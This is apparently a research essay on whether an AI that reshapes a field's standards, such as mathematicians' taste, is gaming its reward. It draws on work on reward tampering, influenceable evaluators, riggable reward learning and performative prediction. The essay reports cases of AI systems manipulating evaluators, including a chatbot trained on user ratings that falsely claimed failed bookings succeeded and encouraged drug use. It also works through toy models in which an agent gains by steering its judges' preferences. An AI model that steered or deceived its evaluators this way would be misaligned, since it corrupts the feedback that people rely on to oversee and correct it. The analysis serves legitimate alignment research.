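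That premise is the hardest to check. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. They place this at one end of a spectrum and AlphaGo's move 37 at the other, and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. Mathematical depth is harder to judge than stacking, because everyone knows what a stacked block looks like but nobody has a picture of depth that is independent of the judges.

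The strongest objection is that the AI has gamed nothing, because gaming requires a gap between what the developers want and what they measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes this gap as Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is the true objective and r̃ is the reward that stands in for it. If good mathematics is whatever mathematicians settle on, their verdict is both r* and r̃, so the gap is zero both before and after the shift. Grietzer's view that excellent work is "true by definition" the right thing to shape a practice's values also supports this objection.

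One reply is that gaming is defined by the developers' aim, not the nature of mathematics. If the developers wanted work that today's mathematicians would find deep, they didn't get it if the AI changed the mathematicians' standards instead. This shows that the AI missed its specification, but not that mathematics is worse off. The reply also fails if the developers wanted whatever mathematicians might come to value.

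Another reply appeals to the practice's purpose. Tao thinks a field's consensus can unbalance the field, which makes sense only if a community can be wrong about its own standard. Grietzer says in a note that a practice's selection process should stay closely and continuously related to the best-informed ideals of its members. A shift that bypassed those ideals would be a fault even on his account. But mathematicians may disagree about what mathematics is for, and the AI may have influenced their views on that too.

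A better reply appeals to the judges' earlier reasons. Suppose the judges, as they were before the shift, could see all the new work and everything known about it. If they would not accept the new standard as an improvement, the later verdict no longer reflects what they cared about. This reply keeps the community as the only authority, as the objection requires.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) discusses a formal relative of this test, in which an agent pursues the reward function its users would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Such an agent may ignore a real correction that the users wouldn't have made in that case. Judging a shift by earlier reasons may likewise count against a real advance in taste, so a shift that fails the test is suspect but not certainly bad.

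### Goodhart's law and reward tampering

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives Goodhart's law in its usual form, that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it their target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one variant of the law with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height correlates only imperfectly with skill, so the tallest players will often not be the best.

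*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the relationship between a goal, G, and a measure of it, M. In the strong case, pushing M towards its maximum drives the expected value of G to its minimum. The definition of G stays the same, so anyone who could observe G would see it diverge from M. When an AI changes an open standard, the judges' idea of the goal changes along with their verdicts. They still sincerely admire the work they reward, so they see no divergence that would warn them.

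The nearest variant is adversarial Goodhart, in which the AI manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set it aside because the models of the time were too weak for it. More recently, Wang and colleagues described how AI systems and their evaluators adapt to each other and often settle on shared blind spots. Their account still defines the failure by a true objective that the evaluator misses, whereas influence over a standard can change what people take the true objective to be.

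Reward tampering is closer, because the agent changes how it is scored. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking a condition the designers relied on. In their example, an agent in a simple grid world should collect diamonds, but certain squares control whether rocks or diamonds earn points. An agent that steps on one of these squares to make rocks earn points has tampered with its reward function.

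Mathematicians have no similar rule that what referees read must not change them, since referees read partly to learn. An AI can thus shift referees' tastes without breaking any stated condition. If developers adopted such a condition, for instance that no single producer should shape most referees' tastes, breaking it would be tampering. Authors also use the labels differently. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, whereas Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one of the problems to overcome in solving specification gaming.

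### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI writes long proofs that a proof checker has verified line by line. Referees accept them because the theorems matter, and after some years readers come to think short proofs lack substance. If a panel from this community ranks an old, correct short proof lower than the other panel does, given the same information, the AI has influence over the standard. Whether this counts as gaming depends on why tastes changed. If the long proofs exposed errors that short ones tend to hide, judges who already valued correctness would have had reason to approve of the change, and premise 4 is false. If readers merely got used to length, premise 4 holds.

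The next AI writes excellent surveys, and the problems it puts in the opening pages come to seem central. Every sentence in the surveys may be true, but Carroll and colleagues point out that true statements can also manipulate, as when someone keeps a friend off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. The definition is hard to apply to this case. A survey that reveals an unexpected link between two problems gives judges new information, so they may rank a problem higher without having changed their standard. But a problem also becomes more important when more people work on it, because a solution then helps more people, and the surveys may have drawn those people in. Giving both panels the same information would then hide part of the AI's effect. A stricter comparison would ask the panels to set aside how many people currently work on each problem.

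Finally, suppose an AI trains most of a field's new referees and publishes nothing. The older referees rank papers as before, so a study that followed individual judges would find no change. The panels would still differ, because the AI has changed who judges through teaching, which is a nominal channel. The AI has influenced the standard without any success under it. This is specification gaming only if the new referees' verdicts also determine the AI's own score, for example because its developers measure its teaching by how highly its former students rate it.

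## When an agent gains by moving the standard

An AI that fills a field's journals or trains its referees may change what the field admires without any incentive to do so. It has an incentive if the change would raise its own score by more than the effort of making the change would lower it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, have built models that show when an agent has this incentive.

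### Evaluators who can change

The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an agent can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

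- S, the states of the world.
- Θ, the states the evaluator can be in, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the agent's actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the evaluator from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that an evaluator in state θ gives to that step.

The agent's action can now change the evaluator as well as the world, and the evaluator can score the same step differently in different states. The model does not specify which score counts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every evaluator state that can arise.

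In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first exposure −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them and plans at least three steps ahead, it gets the highest total by converting him. This looks like manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that influence with the same mathematics can seem desirable in a different story. The same numbers might describe MacIntyre's listener, who can't hear what is good in Bartók's last quartets until she has learned to.

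Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the evaluator if θ develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective gives the agent an incentive to influence the evaluator if every policy that is best under that objective does so. As with the two panels of mathematicians, applying the definition requires knowing what would have happened without the AI. The model also has only one evaluator, though Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could stand for the combined preferences of a group, which is the version a practice would need.

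### An illustration with five papers

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Judges mark each mathematical work for depth and for power, meaning the range of problems its methods can solve, and combine the marks as

score = (1 − w) × depth + w × power

The weight on power, w, starts at 0.3 and plays the part of θ. The AI can write two types of work. Type 1 has depth 7 and power 3, so it scores 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. Type 2 has depth 4 and power 8, and scores 5.2. Each type 2 work that the judges read raises w by 0.1, while type 1 works leave w alone. The AI writes five works in all. If it always writes type 2, the rounds go like this:

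| Round | w | Type 1 would score | Type 2 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Always writing type 1 earns 5 × 5.8 = 29.0, and always writing type 2 earns 30.0. But by the original standard, the five type 2 works are worth only 5 × 5.2 = 26.0. From the second round on, type 2 is better by the judges' current standard, so someone who checked each choice against the standard at the time would find only the first choice slightly worse than the alternative.

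Much depends on whether w rises and by how much. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives some reason to expect a rise. It reviews research finding that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A referee who hesitantly accepts a type 2 paper might therefore like the next one better. But a rise of 0.1 per paper is very large. If each paper raised w by only 0.01, an agent would gain from always writing type 2 only over 32 rounds or more. An ordinary author would rarely have a reason to try this, but a system that wrote much of a field's literature might.

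### Whose standard should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means to serve an evaluator who changes. We can apply each to the illustration, assuming w would have stayed at 0.3 without the AI.

| Notion | Standard that scores the works | Best plan over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one in force when the AI writes each work | Always type 2 (30.0) |
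| Final reward | The one in force at the end | Always type 2 (36.0) |
| Initial reward | The original one | Always type 1 (29.0) |
| Natural shifts reward | The one that would have been in force without the AI | Always type 1 (29.0) |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one in force, but the AI may not alter its course | Always type 1 (29.0) |
| Myopic reward | The one in force, for the present work only | Type 1 each time |
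| Privileged reward | One that somebody has picked as correct | Type 1 if the chosen w is below 0.375, type 2 if above |
| ParetoUD | Every standard that could arise | Depends on what inaction means |

Real-time reward is the objective that leads the AI to convert Bob, although it looks respectful because people rate each moment as they live it. Final reward uses people's judgments in hindsight, on the theory that these are better. It gives the AI even more freedom, because people's earlier views are ignored. In the illustration, always writing type 2 is already worthwhile over two rounds. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

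Initial reward removes the gain from moving w, but it causes what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he drifts away. Likewise, an AI mathematician that always used the standard of 2026 would keep writing to that standard after mathematicians had found good reasons to change it. This objective can even cause influence itself. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him one even though he is unhappy.

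Natural shifts reward allows for change that would have happened anyway. If w would have risen by 0.05 a round without the AI, the AI would write type 1 twice and type 2 three times. But this reward doesn't count any improvement in taste that only the AI's own work could bring about. The constrained version also forbids any departure from the natural course. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

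Their proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence as long as it is unambiguously desirable, which means that every evaluator state that can arise must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if every evaluator rates it at least as highly and at least one rates it more highly. Under this rule, Bob's system can only leave him alone, because the original Bob objects to anything else.

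In the illustration, the result depends on what would have filled the journal pages without the AI. If the pages would have stayed blank and counted for nothing, the AI can always write type 2 works and meet the condition, because any work is better than none under any weighting. In that case the condition doesn't protect the standard. If human authors would have filled the pages with type 1 works, writing type 2 works fails the condition under the original weighting, and the AI is allowed to write only what people would have written anyway.

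The remaining option is to give priority to one standard, such as the one people would hold if they were better informed. This works if the standard is the right one, but somebody has to choose it, and mathematicians disagree about depth and power. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious AI or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

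Kanwal and Tran ask designers to govern how preferences develop, instead of choosing one preference to satisfy. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This is the right thing to ask of an AI mathematician, but the hardest part of the choice remains. After five type 2 works, the judges might sincerely endorse their new weighting on reflection, and someone would still have to decide whether an endorsement formed that way counts.

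### How far ahead the agent plans

At w = 0.3, an AI that plans only one work ahead will always write type 1, because type 1 scores 5.8 and type 2 scores 5.2. Under real-time scoring, an AI that plans two or three works ahead will do the same. Over four works, always writing type 1 and always writing type 2 tie at a total of 23.2, and over five, always writing type 2 scores higher.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simple case, in which the evaluator has two possible states and the AI can irreversibly move it from one to the other. If the AI can earn a higher average reward in the new state than it ever could in the old one, then influencing the evaluator is the best policy under real-time reward, given a long enough planning horizon. The illustration has more than two states but follows the same pattern. After seven type 2 works, w reaches 1 and each further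 type 2 work scores 8.0, so the early loss of 0.6 becomes trivial.

Shortening the horizon has two weaknesses. First, it works in the illustration only because w starts below 0.375, the point where the two types score the same. If human authors or a rival AI pushed w up to 0.38, type 2 would score slightly higher, so the one-step AI would write it. That would raise w further, and the AI would move the judges all the way to w = 1 without planning to.

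An agent with a short horizon can also miss later harms that would otherwise have stopped it. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement today but makes users trust later recommendations less. A one-step recommender always chooses clickbait, which a recommender that plans further ahead avoids. An AI mathematician with a short horizon might similarly flood a field with flashy results that referees soon tire of.

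### Grietzer's rule when the standard moves

The decision rule in Grietzer's essay in The Gradient lets an agent accept a mild loss of excellence now for a large gain later. Writing the first type 2 work brings both, so the rule allows it.

Let f, the value of the present act, be the work's score, and let g, the value of future acts, be half the amount by which the total future score exceeds 22, up to a maximum of 2. Suppose each future work is scored by the standard in force at the time. If the AI writes type 1 now, the best it can earn over the next four rounds is 23.2, so the act is worth 5.8 + 0.6 = 6.4. If it writes type 2 now and continues to do so, it earns 24.8 over those rounds, so the act is worth 5.2 + 1.4 = 6.6, and the AI therefore chooses type 2.

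If the future works are scored by today's standard, writing type 2 brings no later reward. The AI's best option afterwards is to return to type 1. Writing type 2 is then worth 5.2 + 0.6 = 5.8, so the AI writes type 1 instead.

The shape of g also matters. If the same 2 points are spread evenly over all possible future totals from 0 to 40, type 1 scores higher even under tomorrow's standard, 6.96 to 6.44. So the tight bound on g isn't enough to determine whether the AI will give up 0.6. For training, Grietzer suggests capping the total with a curve that levels off. Such a curve is steep at low totals and flat at high ones, so whether the AI gave up the 0.6 would depend on how much excellent work it expected to do.

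The bound protects only against sacrifices, and the agent has none to make after the first round. At w = 0.4 the judges rate type 2 above type 1, so both f and g favour type 2. The same would happen with kindness if people's idea of it changed, because each new act would look better than the alternative.

### Learning a standard that the learner can change

In the illustration, the judges score the AI directly. An AI could instead try to learn what mathematicians value and then act on what it has learned. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn and act at the same time, and so can affect what they learn.

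"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" describes a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix the right reward function, or the probability of each one, and the agent's history only helps it find out which world it is in. It is unriggable if the average reward function the agent can expect to learn is the same whatever policy it follows, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable.

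Their running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, because success in banking comes more easily. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals the same answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, both careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but whenever the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.

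Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it gains when the other side wins. Each reward function still has a one-half chance of being chosen, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

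Riggable processes can also make an agent waste effort by every standard it might adopt. If asking the mother takes one point off the child's reward, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking her loses a point under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of waste under some relabelling of its reward functions.

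The same can happen in the illustration. Suppose the AI can also write a weak paper promoting powerful methods, with depth 3 and power 6, which raises w by 0.3. This paper is worse than a type 2 work by any weighting. But if the AI follows it with four type 2 works, w ends at 1.0, and the five works are worth 6 + 4 × 8 = 38 by that standard. Five type 2 works are worth 36 by the standard they lead to. An AI that tries to do as well as possible by the standard it ends up with would therefore prefer to write the weak paper in place of a type 2 work.

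Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid with money at one end and a stethoscope at the other. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent avoided asking them, because an answer would have committed it to the less profitable career, and went straight to the money. It scored 4.9 points by its own count, but −0.1 by the career its parents would have chosen. An AI mathematician might similarly avoid asking referees a question whose answer would lower the value of the work it does best.

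They conclude that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That seems to include any living practice, because practitioners revise their standards partly in response to the work. An uninfluenceable standard could still change through discovery. For example, if type 2 methods solved problems that mathematicians already cared about, the AI's papers would reveal a fact relevant to the standard. But someone would need to know in advance the rule for deriving standards from facts about the world. No such rule existed for portraits before Rembrandt, so it is hard to say whether he showed people what a good portrait was or taught them to want a different one.

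### Predictions that change their target

A closely related theory concerns predictions that affect the outcomes they are about, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When people use a model with parameters θ (now the predictor's settings, not an evaluator's state), it produces a distribution of data D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average error on data from D(θ).

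A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from its use. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that results from its own use. The two can differ, as a version of the biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Without a program's predictions, referees would accept 70 per cent of papers in one style and 30 per cent in another. When they see the predictions, their acceptance rate moves 2 points up for every 10 points that a prediction is above 50 per cent, and 2 points down for every 10 points below.

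If the program predicts 70 per cent acceptance for the favoured style, referees accept 74 per cent. If its developers retrain it to predict 74, referees accept 74.8. Retraining settles at 75, where prediction and result agree, so this model is stable. But the model with the lowest average squared error predicts about 83 per cent, and referees then accept about 77. Overstating the acceptance rate lowers the error because it makes the verdicts more lopsided, and lopsided verdicts are easier to predict. This model's error is about 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

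*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides a model's success into learning, or doing well on the data as they stand, and steering, or changing the data so that the model does better. Of the 30.0 points for five type 2 works, 26.0 come from the standard as the AI found it and 4.0 from steering. Type 1 works score 29.0 without any steering. *Performative Power* (2022) connects steering to market position, since a firm can steer only as far as its predictions move people. This fits the finding that the plan produces a gain sooner for a producer whose papers influence judges more.

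Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model collects there never provide evidence against it. The illustration has two such points for an AI that plans one work ahead. At w = 0.3 it writes type 1 and the judges prefer type 1, and at w = 1 it writes type 2 and they prefer type 2. At either point, the judges would say, if asked, that the AI was doing the right thing.

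The theory is less helpful for judging whether the steering is bad. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in the field look for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. This aim serves whoever runs the model. An AI mathematician that moved w to 1 and wrote only type 2 works would meet it perfectly.

### What trained systems have learned

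As of late 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which an AI deliberately changed a practice's standard of excellence, though several come close to showing parts of this.

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the present round and raised it by a whole point in the next, much as the first type 2 work loses 0.6 and brings a gain later. They set the agent to maximize only its present-round score, so it should never have cooperated. With ordinary training it almost never did, but selection among many copies often made cooperation spread, as it had made high predictions spread in their number-prediction test.

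Even without this selection, an agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent tended to repeat its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the round before. This made cooperation look more rewarding than it was. Designing an agent to ignore the future therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act that way.

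Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected both what readers liked and which readers stayed. Selection among 20 copies of the program made it accurate sooner, but readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift occurred only among programs with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Among less accurate ones, selection was associated with less drift, which suggests that a program must be fairly good at its task before it can exploit such an effect. The readers were a few lines of code written to be changeable, so the experiment shows that selection can produce this effect but doesn't measure how easily real readers change.

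In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, a small chatbot model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through and to encourage drug use by users who liked being encouraged. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the rest.

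The case closest to moving a standard involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. It therefore got better ratings by changing what its evaluators did and how they felt, but nothing suggests that it changed their idea of good advice.

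Williams and colleagues also let the model plan over as many as 10 steps. This produced little more harm than planning over one or two, but training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about whether better methods would find longer schemes. When the model could reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. It would therefore be hard to establish deliberate influence from a model's stated reasons. An AI mathematician might sincerely report that it wrote type 2 works because they were better, and from the second round on the judges would agree.

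*Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows how a model can skew the record of what people prefer without changing anyone's mind. Developers often collect preferences by asking people to choose between two of the model's own responses, without recording why they chose. If the model's better responses also tend to mention a certain brand, people will pick them for their quality, but the reward model trained on those choices can learn to favour the brand as well. Further training then makes the mentions more common. Similarly, if a mathematician AI had a stylistic habit that appeared mostly in its best proofs, a measure built from referees' verdicts could reward the habit even if the referees never came to like it.

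The agent also needs to be good at changing minds. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a small Llama model significantly more persuasive. The model trained with only one other model but became more persuasive to others too, so it hadn't merely learned one listener's weaknesses. It was still less persuasive than the frontier models of the time. The researchers rewarded persuasion directly and used AI models as listeners, so the study shows that training can teach the skill, but not that an AI rewarded for good work would choose to use it on its judges.

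## How a dominant producer can change a community's canon

The five-paper illustration assumed that each type 2 work made its judges value power more. One way papers could do this is by changing the canon of admired examples. A canon changes slowly, mostly without anyone deciding to change it. Teachers replace an old proof with a newer one in their courses, and a generation later few people have read the old one. Whoever writes most of the new work will supply many of the replacements, whatever their motives.

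*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides cultural change into three processes: new ideas and styles appear (variation), people learn them from one another (transmission), and some spread while others fade (selection). It argues that AI now affects all three, since game-playing programs invent strategies, chatbots teach, and recommender systems influence what people see. An AI mathematician could also affect all three by writing papers, explaining them and choosing which earlier papers to build on. It could change the canon through several mechanisms, each of which can fail.

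### Familiarity and imitation

People often come to like what they see repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Adults tend to prefer the French Impressionist paintings that books have reproduced most, while children show no such preference. If an AI's proofs filled the journals, its style would start to feel natural to mathematicians. They would choose more proofs in that style as examples for students, who would then see even more of it.

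Exposure can also make people like a work less. *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, from the University of Leeds, describes an experiment in which people saw paintings by the Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called kitsch. With more exposure, they liked Millais more and Kinkade less. But the researchers, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), recall that they had considered using other supposedly bad paintings and dropped them because they had come to like them. So the experiment gives little reason to expect that people will generally tire of bad work.

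Students also copy a style before they are able to judge it. A student imitates the proofs in her course, her first papers resemble them, and later she teaches from similar ones. A style spreads this way only if people can reproduce it and have a reason to keep it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes a 2022 experiment in which people copied an AI's unintuitive but better solution, though later learners did not adopt it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies three conditions for lasting influence: the strategy must be non-trivial, people must be able to learn it, and it must offer a clear advantage. Learners can see that advantage in their scores on a problem-solving task, but the depth of a proof can't be scored. An AI's mathematical style might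 therefore need a famous result to help it spread and last.

### Work that builds on work

A theorem looks more central when later work uses it. Grietzer, in an essay in The Gradient, treats a theorem's tendency to lead to such work as part of its excellence. An AI that writes most of the later papers could therefore make its earlier papers look central by using them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has ten founding papers by an AI and ten by people. The next year, the AI writes 900 papers and people write 100. Each new paper cites three founding papers, and the AI and the people each give 80 per cent of their citations to their own side's papers. The AI's founding papers then get 222 citations each on average, and the human ones get 78. If we count only citations by people, the AI's founding papers average 6 each and the human ones average 24.

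The mechanism fails if the community looks at who wrote the papers that build on the founding ones. Ignoring the AI's citations isn't always fair, though, because its 900 papers may have shown that its founding papers were fruitful. To find out, someone would have to check whether the 900 papers solved problems that mathematicians already wanted solved.

*Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) describes a similar effect that doesn't depend on AI. The philosopher Imre Lakatos defined a research programme as a series of theories built around a core of assumptions that its members protect from challenge. Papers that consolidate the core entrench it further and weaken the competition between programmes, whereas disruptive papers can replace it. According to the paper, talk of stagnation across many disciplines is still highly speculative. An AI good at extending existing theories could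 produce consolidating papers much faster than people could produce disruptive ones, though a capable AI might write disruptive papers too.

### Problems and vocabulary

A dominant producer also influences what other people work on. An AI solves the problems that suit its methods, and each solution suggests further questions and provides tools for answering them. Students looking for a thesis topic choose those questions because they can make progress on them. Newcomers then see how many people work in the area and assume it is important.

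This is less likely if physics, engineering or other branches of mathematics keep supplying problems of their own. It can also backfire if the AI finishes an area so quickly that students find nothing left to do and go elsewhere. An AI could also widen the choice of problems. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues discuss systems that look for plausible hypotheses outside the areas where scientists concentrate.

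Newcomers often read a survey before the original papers. The survey's author decides which results belong together, what to call them and which to leave out. Students then search for papers under those names, and teachers use the names as course headings, so ideas the survey omitted become harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports the view that large AI models summarise and reorganise human culture and return "lossy" versions of it, with some of the information missing. If AI systems write new surveys from old ones, these losses could accumulate.

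Nobody has to intend the resulting change in vocabulary. *Technohybridism* (2026) draws on a theory that language changes as the unintended result of many deliberate acts of communication. AI adds new variants, but people and institutions still select among them. Mathematicians can prevent one survey from setting a whole field's vocabulary by writing rival surveys or assigning students the original papers.

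### Crowding out

An AI's work could displace other styles even if nobody liked it better. Suppose a mathematician has time to read 50 papers a year in a field where people publish 1,000. If an AI adds 9,000 a year and she picks at random, only about five of the papers she reads will be by people. Human authors will have fewer readers and attract fewer students. Eventually nobody may be left who can teach some of the older styles, and readers who would have preferred those styles will never come across them.

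In practice, readers don't pick at random. They can search by author or style, and journals can reserve space for styles that would otherwise disappear. People may also value human work for its own sake. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues point out that the car didn't end people's interest in running as a sport. But runners no longer carry the mail, and human styles of proof could likewise survive as a pastime without much effect on the main journals' standards.

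### Feedback through training data

New AI models learn partly from published work. If the canon already includes many AI-written papers, the next model will learn to treat their style as normal and write more papers like them, which later models will learn from. Each round of training favours what was already common. *Machine culture*, by Brinkmann and colleagues, describes an extreme form of this called model collapse, in which repeated training on AI-generated data narrows a model's output to a few types.

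*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those posts and articles became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The posts and articles may not have caused this, since models with similar training might develop similar personas anyway.

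Developers can weaken this feedback by filtering AI work out of the training data or by including enough human work. An anchored criterion can also help. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself and studied no human games, so a distorted record of human games could not have misled it. An AI mathematician can similarly learn correctness from a proof checker, but it still has to learn from people, or from their writing, what they consider deep.

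### A model of a moving canon

A small model can show how an AI's share of the work affects the canon. This is an illustration with invented numbers. Place each work on a line according to its style, from short and conceptual at 0 to long and exhaustive at 1. The canon's average position is c, the AI's style is a, and the AI writes a share s of all new work. In each period, the field replaces a fraction k of its canon with new work, in proportion to what each side writes. People copy the canon, so their work is also at c on average. The new position is

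new c = (1 − k)c + k[sa + (1 − s)c] = c + ks(a − c)

The gap between the canon and the AI's style therefore shrinks by a fraction ks each period. With k = 0.1, the results are as follows:

| AI's share of new work | Gap closed each period | Periods needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 69 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 7.3 |

An AI that writes any share of the papers eventually moves the canon all the way to its own standards, because nothing pulls the canon the other way. A larger share only makes this happen faster. If a period is a year, an AI that writes a tenth of the papers takes longer than a mathematician's career to close half the gap. One that writes nine tenths takes about as long as a student needs to go from starting university to earning a doctorate, so the community has much less time to notice.

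People also get their taste from elsewhere, such as old books and other fields. Suppose each human work lies a fifth of the way from the canon to some independent style h. The canon then settles at

c = [sa + 0.2(1 − s)h] ÷ [s + 0.2(1 − s)]

If the AI writes half of the new work, the canon settles five sixths of the way from h to a. Even if the AI writes only a sixth, the canon settles halfway. When the AI writes half of the work, people can hold the canon at the halfway point only if they ignore it completely and always write at h.

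The result changes if developers retrain the AI on the canon. Suppose the AI writes half of the new work, people only copy the canon, and each period retraining moves the AI's style 5 per cent of the way towards the canon. The AI and the canon then meet halfway between their starting points. If people also keep pulling towards h, both eventually return to h, though in the long run the remaining distance halves only about every 146 periods. Training on the canon can therefore move the AI back towards human taste, as long as people keep applying their own taste.

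The model leaves out a great deal:

- It reduces style to a single line. A real field could split into two schools, and the average would describe neither.
- It ignores quality. Suppose judges admit the AI's works to the canon half as often as human ones. An AI that writes half of the papers then supplies a third of the new canon, and the gap takes about 20 periods to halve instead of 13.5.
- It keeps the AI's share constant. Crowding out could raise the share, and people could lower it by using less AI.
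- It treats all old works as equally replaceable, whereas a few classics may shape taste for centuries.

It also doesn't show whether the change is bad. If the AI's proofs are better for reasons the judges accepted before the change, the canon should move towards them.

### Early popularity and steady supply

How far quality can resist such a drift depends partly on how strongly people follow one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the rest also saw how often earlier listeners had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group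 into eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and listeners saw only the downloads from their own world.

In all eight worlds, success was more unequal than among the people who chose independently. The same song could do much better in one world than in another. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them at random on a grid. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

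An AI that publishes early and often could give its papers a similar head start in reading lists and citation counts. Mathematicians would find it hard to tell how much of the resulting canon was due to the head start, because they have only one history. Salganik and colleagues note that success within a single world can seem predictable in retrospect. But their experiment changed what listeners knew about other people's choices, and no single producer had made most of the songs.

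Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the songs' popularity figures in a follow-up with 12,207 people, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal didn't last across the market as a whole.

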